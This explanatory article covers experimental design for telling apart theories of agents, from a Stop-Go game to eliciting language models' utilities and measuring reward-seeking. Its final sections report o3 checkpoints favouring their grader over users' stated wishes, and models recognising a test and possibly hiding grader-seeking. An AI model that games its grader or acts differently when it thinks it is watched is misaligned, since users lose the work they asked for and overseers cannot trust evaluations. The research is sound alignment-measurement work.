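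In the third theory, *fictitious play*, players predict their opponents' moves from earlier rounds and choose the best reply. Every theory also has parameters for how often players slip and choose at random, how fast they learn, and how badly they misjudge π.

### Why a smaller prize is more informative

The equilibrium and no-updating theories agree about Player 1 in world a. They disagree about Player 2 and about Player 1 in world b, where the size of the disagreement depends on the prize. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence per match if the equilibrium theory is true, players know π exactly, and they make one choice in five by coin toss.

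| Top prize A | Goes in world b, equilibrium | Goes in world b, no updating | Bits per match | Matches to reach odds of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 4.3 |
| 3.33 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 7.8 |

Player 2's choice contributes 0.74 bits in every row, and Player 1's choice contributes the rest. A larger prize makes Right more attractive to Player 2, so in equilibrium Player 1 can go less often in world b and still leave Player 2 unsure which move to choose. At A = 6, Player 1's equilibrium behaviour is already close to what the no-updating theory predicts.

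The top row deserves some suspicion. If A is 2.001, the no-updating theory predicts that Player 2 will pick Right every time, apart from slips, for an average gain of 0.0005. If A is exactly 2, it predicts that Player 2 will choose at random, and the yield drops to 0.27 bits, the lowest of all. Balietti and colleagues ran the game at exactly 2 because no player could tell 2.000 from 2.001. Their own calculation was less abrupt because it averaged over the ways players might misjudge π. Theories with sudden switches can still make a test look good because of a prediction that nobody would believe of real people. A softmax version of the theory would remove the jump.

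### Searching 400 versions of the game

The full calculation covered all three theories, three rounds and five pairs of players at once. A pair can produce 8 outcomes in a round, because Player 2 makes a choice even when Player 1 stops. Five pairs can produce 8⁵ = 32,768 results in one round and about 3.5 × 10¹³ in three. With 400 versions of the game and 56,644 parameter settings, an exhaustive search would take about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations.

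Balietti and colleagues scored each version of the game by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium theory's predictions for a complete set of results and the average of its rivals' predictions, weighted by each rival's probability. Like T-optimality, this score assumes that one particular theory is true.

To avoid the exhaustive search, they drew random settings of the adjustable numbers, simulated 10,000 sets of results for a version of the game, and counted how often each theory produced each set. After scoring a few versions spread across the range, they fitted a smooth surface to the scores. They then alternated between evaluating versions that might score highest and versions whose scores were most uncertain, until the surface barely changed. This took about an hour on a laptop, whereas the exhaustive search had taken 72 hours on a computing cluster for a game with only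 two players.

The best version had π = 0.5 and A as close to 2 as possible. A later analysis, which added a fourth theory and used a score averaged over all the theories, gave the same answer.

### What the experts chose

Balietti and colleagues emailed a survey to 811 researchers, including authors and attendees from conferences on behavioural economics and online experiments. It explained the game and four theories, and asked which values of A and π would best separate the theories. Of the 148 people who started the survey, 55 finished it, half of them in less than about 11 minutes. Their answers were scattered over most of the permitted range, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

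The experts' most common answer was π = 0.5 with A = 6. The probability was right, but the prize was the largest allowed, three times the computed prize.

The experts had a reason for their choice, since experimental economists generally accept that larger rewards make people pay more attention. The calculation ignores this effect because the theories assume the same rate of mistakes at every prize. But attention would have to fall a lot at smaller prizes to reverse the ranking. In the simplified example, players at A = 2.5 would have to choose at random about a third of the time, instead of a fifth, before the game became as uninformative as it is at A = 6.

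The survey is a fairly weak test of expertise, because a researcher planning a real study would spend more than 11 minutes on the design and might simulate the theories first.

### What the players did

Four of the five versions were the computed best, the computed worst, one in between, and the experts' most common choice. The fifth, with π = 0.5 and A = 3.33, came from El-Gamal and Palfrey, who had run the game in 1996 and devised the design method that Balietti and colleagues improved. Balietti's team ran sessions of 14 people, replaced anyone who dropped out with a program, and discarded every match the program could have influenced.

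The theories' odds were furthest apart at A = 2 and A = 3.33, both in the region the calculation had rated as informative. Balietti and colleagues concluded that the computed version distinguishes the theories with less data than the experts' version. In the simplified example, the experts' version needs about 2.4 times as many matches, and each top prize costs three times as much.

The equilibrium theory fitted the data best overall, but fictitious play did better in the experts' version. A theory of how people play should hold for both large and small prizes, so the researchers added a fourth, based on *reinforcement learning*, in which players don't reason about their opponents and tend to repeat whatever has worked before. It fitted the data better than the other three in all five versions.

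Someone who had run only the computed version would probably have chosen the equilibrium theory, while someone who had run only the experts' version would have chosen fictitious play. The calculation found a good test for separating the three theories it was given, but it couldn't show that a better theory was missing.

### What fixed and adaptive designs each offer

The word "adaptive" in the study's title refers to the search through possible games. The researchers chose all five versions before anyone played, so the players faced a fixed test suite. This helped when the fourth theory was added later, because the researchers could score it on existing data from versions across the whole range. If they had chosen versions adaptively as results came in, they would have concentrated on those that separated the first three theories, which might have revealed little about the fourth.

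Fixed suites also make agents easy to compare, because every agent gets the same levels and the investigator can compare raw counts. If instead one agent takes the coin in 60% of easy levels and another takes it in 60% of hard ones, the investigator has to estimate how difficult the levels were, and the comparison is only as good as that estimate.

Researchers can register a fixed suite in advance, publishing the tests and the planned analysis before they have any results, so they cannot adjust either to suit the outcome. With an adaptive design, they can register only the rule for choosing tests, and critics then have to check that the researchers followed it.

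Time can matter as much as the number of tests. If each test takes an hour and the investigator has 20 machines, a fixed suite of 60 tests takes three hours. An adaptive series of 20 tests takes 20 hours, because each test has to wait for the previous result. As a compromise, the investigator can choose tests in batches. Six batches of five take six hours and allow five revisions to the plan. The delay matters less in studies of many people, since participants can each do their own adaptive series at the same time.

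An adaptive design can also go wrong early. An investigator who began with the experts' version of the Stop-Go game would have ranked fictitious play first and chosen the next tests with that theory in mind. If the list of theories is complete and their predictions are accurate, later results will correct the mistake after a few poorly chosen tests. But the error can last if the model of the agent is wrong. A fixed suite can also lead to a wrong conclusion, but its early results don't affect which tests come next.

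Adaptive choice is most useful when the best next test depends on the agent, as it did when testing how far the mouse would walk. The best next question about a person's attitude to risk also depends on the person. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will refuse a coin toss that wins 12 or loses more than 6, while someone who weighs them equally will risk losing almost 12, so no short list of questions suits both. Economists, including Wang, Filiba and Camerer, have therefore developed methods that choose each question about a person's preferences based on their earlier answers.

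*Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (Aushev, Putkonen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the delay between questions. Many theories in psychology are programs that can simulate a person's answers but provide no formula for the probability of a particular answer. Choosing the next test for such theories could take an hour. The paper's method searches for informative tests using far fewer simulations, which cut the time to under a minute in most cases. On simulated people doing tasks that involved memory, signal detection and risky choices, it was about as accurate as methods that have the exact formulas. A minute is still a long time for a volunteer to wait between questions, but it is short enough for a break between blocks of questions.

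#### A computed design for a slot-machine game

Valentin and colleagues tested a computed design on people with a *bandit task*, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out with different unknown probabilities. They compared three theories of how people balance using an option that has done well against trying others. The design consisted of the payout probabilities in each block of choices.

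In one theory, people repeat a choice that has just paid out, and after a miss they explore, favouring the options that seem most promising. In another, they usually take the option with the best record, sometimes explore at random, and may have a habit of repeating or avoiding their last choice. An option that always pays can't distinguish the theories, because both kinds of player stay with it. An option that usually pays is more useful because, after a rare miss, the first kind of player is more likely to leave, while the second usually stays since the record is still good.

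In simulations and with online participants, the computed designs identified the best theory for each person more efficiently than designs common in the literature. They also estimated each theory's parameters more precisely.

Like Balietti and colleagues, they chose the design before collecting data. Both studies therefore show the gain that can come from computing a test instead of choosing one by intuition or convention, but not the further gain from adapting it to each person.

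### Language models as test designers

The calculations above all require someone to write down the theories first. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, gave that job to language models. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two theories written as programs. A language model proposes an experiment on which the two disagree and a way to measure the disagreement. After people have given their answers, a language model judges why the weaker theory failed, another revises or replaces it, and the cycle repeats.

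The participants chose between two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. For example, three experts might have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with the first recommending product A and the other two recommending B. People using a strategy called take-the-best follow the most reliable expert who has a preference, so they choose A. People using the weighted-additive strategy add up the reliabilities of the experts who recommend each product, so they choose B, by 1.5 to 0.9.

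Jagadish and colleagues first checked whether AutoCog could recover a known strategy from simulated answers. The starting theories typically missed the true choice rates by about 26 percentage points, and the best theory after five cycles missed them by about 5. Recovery got worse as they replaced more of the answers with coin tosses. Because the standard strategies appear in a language model's training data, they also tested unusual ones. AutoCog found several of these in five cycles, such as alternating between the two options. Two others, including one that goes against the majority of experts, needed up to 20 cycles.

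The system then ran ten online studies with 250 people. The typical error of its best theory fell from about 30 percentage points after the first cycle to about 10 after the fifth. Better theories and well-chosen tests both contributed to that improvement, so it doesn't measure the quality of the tests alone.

One of the final theories puts the rival strategies on a single scale by raising each reliability to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 0 makes all experts count equally, a power of 1 gives the weighted-additive strategy, and a large power approaches take-the-best. For the two products above, the choice switches from B to A at a power of about 4, so that test shows whether a person's power is above or below that value. An investigator could then change the reliabilities to move the switching point and narrow the range of powers that fit the person's choices.

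AutoCog's adaptive search also produced a theory in which differences between high ratings matter less than differences between low ones. Jagadish and colleagues then confirmed the theory's distinctive predictions using a fixed test in a preregistered study with new participants.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) measured test design more directly, using a complete list of hypotheses. Their benchmark has 200 simulated chemical reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. In each of five rounds, a language model picks the starting concentrations and receives feedback on how well each mechanism fits all the results so far. If the mechanisms are equally likely at first, identifying the right one takes 4.3 bits of information.

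One study compared ten models with two simpler methods, one that fixed five well-spread experiments in advance and one that adapted to the results but had no knowledge of the mechanisms. The strongest models beat both, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not do so just by spreading its experiments widely or trying extreme conditions. The most accurate method was a calculation that fitted every mechanism to the data, simulated each one under many possible conditions, and picked the condition with the highest approximate information gain.

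Kuroki and colleagues also looked for the step where the weaker models went wrong. Two language models graded 1,200 records of the tested models' reasoning. The weaker models could often tell which mechanisms were still plausible and how those differed. They were less reliable at choosing conditions that would expose the difference, and at predicting what each mechanism would produce there. The strongest models scored well on all these steps. Chemists who graded some of the same records supported the finding about predictions more clearly than the one about choosing conditions.

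The calculation had a working simulator for every hypothesis, an advantage that investigators studying people rarely have. AutoCog's language models write such simulators, since each theory is a program. An earlier system, *webppl-oed* by Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, takes formal models and a description of the possible experiments, then searches for the experiments with high expected information gain. An investigator could therefore use a language model to write the theories and a calculation to choose the test.

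## Estimating a language model's preferences from selected comparisons

AutoCog and the chemistry benchmark used language models as experimenters, but other researchers study a language model's own preferences by asking which of two outcomes it would prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with a single letter.

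Here a goal hypothesis is a list of 500 numbers, called *utilities*, one for each outcome. The higher an outcome's utility, the more often the model should choose it. Each test asks the model to choose between two outcomes, and the investigator has to decide which pairs are worth asking about.

### Turning choices into utilities

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times, swapped the positions of the two options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 for human judgments. In the *Thurstonian* model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. For outcomes x and y, this gives

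P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the agent picks x 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, it picks x only 59% of the time.

The *Bradley–Terry* model gives each outcome a single score θ:

P(x over y) = exp(θₓ) / (exp(θₓ) + exp(θᵧ))

This is the softmax rule for two options at temperature 1. A utility gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, the colleague's chance of walking to the café. The two models make similar predictions when every outcome has the same spread. In both, only the differences between utilities affect the choices, as with the mouse's squares.

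The investigator chooses the utilities that make the observed answers most probable, then checks how well they predict the remaining answers. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the model's choices don't follow one consistent ranking.

### Which pairs to ask about

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, such as an AI tutor letting a learner find a pattern unaided. The study asked about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five in each order, which took 102,960 calls to the model. The same design with 500 outcomes would cover 124,750 pairs and take about 1.25 million calls.

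Ranking the outcomes would take far fewer comparisons if the agent never contradicted itself. There are about 2³⁷⁶⁷ ways to rank 500 outcomes, so finding the right one from yes-or-no answers takes at least 3,767 questions in the worst case. Merge sort, which uses earlier answers to choose each comparison, needs at most 3,989. A fixed test suite would need all 124,750 pairs, because any pair it left out might be neighbours in the ranking, and no other comparison would reveal which came first. Adaptive choice therefore cuts the number of questions by about 97%, a much larger gain than in the Stop-Go game or most of the mazes.

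Real answers are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues used a loop that tolerates mistakes:

1. Pair the outcomes at random so that each appears in the same number of comparisons, ask about those pairs, and fit the Thurstonian model.
2. For every pair not yet asked about, compute the gap between the two estimated means and count how many comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
3. Keep the pairs that are low on both measures, and pick a batch from them at random. If there are too few, relax the limits, then fill up with random pairs.
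4. Ask about the new pairs, refit the model, and repeat from step 2.

They report that this predicted choices more accurately than the same number of random pairs did. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a similar adaptive procedure with 500 items, in five rounds of five partners per item. That came to 12,500 comparisons, a tenth of all pairs and about three times what merge sort would need with a perfectly consistent agent.

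### Near-ties and informative pairs

The loop tends to pick near-ties, but a near-tie isn't always informative. This table gives the expected information gain from one answer for five invented pairs. The uncertainty column is the standard deviation of the investigator's estimate of the gap. Both outcomes have a spread of 1 except in the last row.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty about the gap | Information gain (bits) |
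|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, both outcomes often compared | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Near-tie, both rarely compared | 0 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Moderate gap, both rarely compared | 1 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Wide gap, both rarely compared | 4 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Near-tie, both rarely compared, spreads of 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the gap would rate the three near-ties equally, although one of them yields 30 times as much information as another. If the investigator already knows that two outcomes are almost equal, the next answer is close to random and adds almost no information. Mazeika and colleagues' second filter, the count of earlier comparisons, removes most such pairs. With both filters, the rule approximates information gain fairly well and takes little computation.

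The substitute fails in two situations. First, it passes over an outcome that has won all 40 of its comparisons because the count is high. The investigator knows only that this outcome belongs somewhere near the top, so comparing it with another top outcome would be useful. Second, the substitute ignores the spreads, so it can waste questions on erratic outcomes like those in the last row, the same mistake as choosing the CoinRun level with the coin beside a monster. The fitted Thurstonian model already estimates the spreads, so an investigator could correct for them without asking more questions.

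The best pair to compare also depends on what the investigator wants to know. *LILO* (2025) describes a search for the best available option in which a language model makes the comparisons. When only a few comparisons were allowed, a rule called qEUBO, which favours pairs likely to include a very good option, led to better final choices. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ranks its own survival above a person's life does not need to know how it ranks unrelated options.

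### What coherence figures measure

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, that ranged widely in size and ability. They measured scale by each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The larger models chose more decisively and consistently, and a single list of utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Autenrieth found that 99.78% of the sampled triples had no cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of GPT-5.1's choices.

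How impressive these figures are depends on which comparisons went into them. Coin-toss answers produce a cycle in 25% of triples. An agent with a perfectly stable Thurstonian ranking can produce nearly as many when the three outcomes are next to each other in that ranking. If it picks the better of two neighbours 60% of the time and answers each of the three questions once, it will produce a cycle 22% of the time. If it picks the better neighbour 95% of the time, that drops to 0.3%. Random triples mostly contain outcomes that are far apart, so they rarely give cycles. Nutter and colleagues use triples that are consecutive in the fitted ranking, which is a harder test, so their cycle rates can't be compared with those from random triples.

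Accuracy has the same problem. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 3 across outcomes and every spread is 1. Even perfect estimates will then predict about 90% of single answers on random pairs, but only about 57% on pairs whose means differ by less than 0.5. An investigator who tests the fit on pairs chosen by the loop will conclude that the language model is much less coherent than it is. An optional last step in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure can instead inflate accuracy. It fills in confident predictions for pairs that were never asked and refits the utilities to them. If any of those pairs ended up in the test set, the fit would be scored partly against its own predictions.

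The solution is to set aside random pairs before the loop starts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) set aside 5% of the pairs, between 459 and 701 for each set of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices on these pairs, and the lowest figure across seven models and four sets of outcomes was 88.9%. Nutter and colleagues point out that their error bars treat the chosen comparisons as fixed. If the early answers had been different, the loop would have asked about other pairs, and the error bars don't account for that.

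#### Order and wording

GPT-4o answered A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and always chose the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering A when it has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and for many models it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

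An investigator who asked in only one order would record an indifferent model as certain of its preference. Nutter and colleagues randomized the order, which stops the model's habit of choosing by position from favouring any outcome in the long run, but position still determines the answer for a pair asked about only once. Adaptive selection makes this worse because it selects near-ties, where the option's letter determines the answer.

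Wording seems to matter less for the overall ranking. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with other phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. Small shifts can still matter when researchers turn utilities into exchange rates. For each kind of good, the team fitted a curve U = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and calculated what quantities of two goods have equal utility. This gave GPT-4o a rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because utility depends on the logarithm of quantity, an error of 0.3 in one curve's b changes the rate by a factor of 1.8 when a = 0.5.

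#### More than one ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single list of utilities is the wrong hypothesis for many models. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. The questions were which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

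If a model's choices depend only on the gap between two options' scores, they must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: when the model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues measured the violations and compared them with what a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when they analyzed each wording and order separately.

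This test doesn't quite apply to the version Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own spread. If x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and x has a spread of 5 while the others have 0.5, the agent picks y over z 92% of the time but x over z only 65% of the time. That breaks the condition even though there is only one ranking. But unequal spreads can't explain a cycle between majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

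They suggest that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. If a model uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy a third of the time each, it will pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each two times in three. Their alternative to a single ranking combines up to five Bradley–Terry rankings with some 50/50 random answers. They tested it by withholding all answers about a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemma.

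The number of rankings in a model is much less certain. On the car dilemma, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was 4.9, close to the cap of five, and the fitting method was unreliable on simulated data with five rankings. Correlated noise could also produce the same pattern, and nothing outside the choices confirms the separate rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the four tasks, which fits the trend towards coherence in larger models. Several other models gave inconsistent answers even about the sizes of cities, which looks more like confusion about particular cities than competing values.

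An investigator using the adaptive loop can miss a mixture of rankings. A model that strongly favours x under one ranking and y under another, using each half the time, looks indifferent on average. The loop will keep comparing x with other outcomes of middling average utility, and the Thurstonian fit will show a wide spread, even though each user encounters a model with a definite preference.

### From utilities to the reasons behind them

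A list of 500 utilities covers only those 500 outcomes. To predict choices about new ones, an investigator can describe outcomes by features, such as the number of lives saved or the money received, and estimate how much weight the agent gives to each feature. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, worked out when comparisons are enough to do this. They distinguish predicting the agent's next choices from recovering its weights.

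Comparisons that the investigator did not choose can be enough to predict an agent's choices. If the agent makes no mistakes, the number required grows only in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. But these comparisons may not reveal the weights the agent gives the features. Suppose one option in every pair offers both more lives and more money. Any agent that values both will choose that option, so the investigator can predict every answer without learning how the agent would trade lives against money. Ge and colleagues proved that for many sources of data, no reasonable number of passive comparisons recovers the weights, even without noise. An investigator who chooses the pairs can recover them efficiently, with or without noise. Here, the investigator could offer more lives against more money and adjust the amounts until the agent switches.

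Noise causes the most trouble near the switching point. If an agent picks the better option 60% of the time, it takes about 65 repetitions for the majority answer to be right with 95% confidence, and if it picks the better option 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800. A source that supplied only near-ties would therefore be nearly useless for prediction, and Ge and colleagues use this to prove that no method can guarantee efficient prediction from noisy passive data in general. They avoid this problem by assuming that the source doesn't supply too many near-ties. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who showed that passive data can reveal the weights if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the pairs vary enough in every feature. In that case the noise helps, as it did with the softmax agent in two mazes.

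Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate reward weights from the text a model writes, without asking it to choose between options. They trained a language model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true goal. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original and treated the trained model's as preferred. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features from a fixed text encoder. They gave each weight a broad normal prior, used the Bradley–Terry formula as the likelihood, and computed an approximate posterior over the weights.

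The posterior also gives the expected information gain of each comparison. An auditor could use this gain to pick the next pair, but Bou and colleagues use it to flag prompts unlike the training data and cases where the inferred reward relies on irrelevant keywords. They divided their data into rounds beforehand, and they track how the posterior narrows from one round to the next.

A narrower posterior is weak evidence that the answer is right, because almost any further comparison narrows a posterior of this kind, even if its features can't express the true reward. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent. If the data determine the sum of two weights well but each weight poorly, with a correlation of −0.95 between them, the approximation makes each weight look more than three times as certain as it is. This hides some of the ambiguity that the audit is meant to measure.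 Their last check is more convincing. They trained the original model again with the inferred reward, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true one.

### Whether a model works for what it ranks highly

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model's utilities predict anything besides its further choices. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four sets of outcomes described numbers of people or animals saved, sorted by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth listed political policies. Each model then had to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or translate a Chinese passage. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

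In each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when promised an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. There were 75 comparisons for each model, task and set of outcomes, 8,400 in all. If a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly, its entries for those outcomes should win more than half the time.

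They won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. The researchers ran several other contrasts with the same tasks and kind of judging to check that the test could detect a difference.

| Entry | Compared with | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
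| Added plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when asked to try harder, so they had room to improve and the judges could detect it. Their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so the outcome could affect quality, and it is less likely that the models ignored the sponsor, which would have made the test useless. However, models may respond to harmful causes for a different reason, because developers train them to avoid helping with harm. Turning on the models' reasoning for the essay task didn't change the main result.

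Every model almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer, yet its essays were no better when more lives were at stake. Some preferences that developers would welcome therefore failed to motivate the models, just as the disturbing ones did.

The fitted utilities still predict some of what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama, Souly and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Utilities seem to predict what a model will choose or recommend much better than how hard it will try, so by the definition used for the mouse and the CoinRun agent,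 they are good goal hypotheses for choices between described outcomes but poor ones for effort.

The tenth of the comparisons with the widest utility gaps deserves another experiment. The high-ranked side won 57.3% of them, the highest share of any tenth. If there is an effect, this is about where it should appear first. Chance would rarely produce such a share in any one group of roughly 390 decided comparisons. But a regression over all the comparisons showed no reliable trend, and the share doesn't rise steadily across the middle groups. Zhou and Ackerman sampled from whole thirds of each ranking so that the result wouldn't depend on a few extreme outcomes. To separate the two hypotheses as fast as possible, an investigator would instead put most of the trials at the extremes, where the predictions differ most.

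Even that would test only whether a promised outcome improves a piece of writing. Zhou and Ackerman left out the newest frontier models because of cost, and they acknowledge that models might pursue their preferences in untested settings. An obvious example is a long task in which the model's own actions determine the outcome.

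## Testing whether a language model serves its grader or its users

A language model that writes good code may be trying to give its users what they want, or it may be trying to get a high score from its *grader*, the program that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both goals lead to the same code. More varied training tasks may not separate the two goals, because a model that works out what each new grader rewards will score well on every task.

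In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to separate the two goals by changing what the model believes its grader rewards. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, since it can earn one without representing a grader at all.

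The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used *checkpoints* from a training run devoted to capabilities. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. None of these had received safety training, so the results don't describe the publicly released o3. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

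A model's written reasoning can help identify its goal, but it misses cases. On tests built to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of runs but aimed their final action at a grader in 39–42%. In other runs, a model considers several parties' wishes at length, and it is unclear whose wishes determined the action.

### When the model recognises the test

The easiest test to run describes conflicting preferences in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues gave models short Python tasks and added a note that the grader wanted one coding style and another party wanted the opposite. They swapped the two preferences in half the runs. The style did not affect whether the code worked. For example, a programmer can build a list in one line with a *list comprehension* or in several lines with a for-loop.

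To check the method, the researchers instructed models to favour one party above all others, and the test correctly identified that party. Without such instructions, the results were unstable. When the note was in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader over two rivals by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added a short label at the start of the message hinting at a hidden bug, GPT-5.5 sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points. The o3 checkpoints always favoured the grader, but the early one did so more strongly than the late one in most versions of the test.

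The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that the note about the grader might be a trap. In another, a model chose the users' style because it expected graders to reward that choice. An investigator who looked only at the code would count that second run as evidence that the model serves users. Once the model recognises the test, the investigator's predictions for both goals are wrong, because a model that wants the grader's approval may try to get it by appearing not to seek it.

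Højmark and colleagues also criticize the prompt-based test for not showing the increase in reward-seeking they had expected during training. This argument is weaker, since that increase is what they were trying to measure. The late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less well than the early one, which would reduce its response to the note whatever its goal.

### Changing the belief about one party

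The researchers therefore kept the conflict out of the prompt. In *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and blog posts as though some claim were true, and researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The trained model tends to answer questions and act as if the claim were true.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a separate experiment on whether Qwen3 acts on what it thinks "Qwen3" believes. The experiment taught the model, through either finetuning or the prompt, that Qwen3 believes some false claim. The model adopted harmless claims to a moderate extent after finetuning, but not at all when the information was only in the prompt.

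In their first design, Højmark and colleagues changed one party's stated wishes at a time. For example, they finetuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and another on documents in which it preferred for-loops, then measured how much the two copies' code differed. They planned to compare this difference with the same measurement for users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. They would then infer that the model served the party whose wishes changed the code most.

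The design failed in a test on models trained to please a known party. The shift was about the same size whichever party the documents described.

One of these models had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then trained it on documents about an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions. When it wrote code, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey EU law, so it used comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. A model that aims to follow the law and one that aims to please a law-abiding leadership write the same code, so the test gives the investigator 0 bits of information about which model they have.

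Belief transfer may partly be a side effect of this kind of finetuning, but the inference is often sensible, since users may well want the code that a grader rewards. A more precise way of implanting beliefs therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that training on so many documents about comprehensions may simply make the model think of comprehensions more often.

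### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The revised design changes beliefs about both the grader and the users, so that the two parties' preferences conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies have seen equal amounts of text about each style, so greater familiarity with comprehensions can't explain a difference between them. A model that serves its users and has learned what they want can no longer satisfy them by copying the grader's style.

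Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each party, with the lengths matched so that it got equal training on both. The documents described what the parties preferred but didn't show AI models complying, because a model might simply imitate such examples. The researchers used three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that catches errors and carries on or code that stops as soon as something is wrong.

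For a style f, let R(grader f, rival not-f) be the share of programs that use f when the copy believes that the grader wants f and the rival wants the opposite. The *log-odds gap* is

Δ = logit R(grader f, rival not-f) − logit R(grader not-f, rival f)

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)], the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers use log-odds because a plain difference in percentages understates changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% gives a gap of 0.36, and a rise from 1% to 10% gives 2.40, although both are nine percentage points. To keep the formula finite when a style never appears, they add one imaginary program with the style and one without it before computing each rate.

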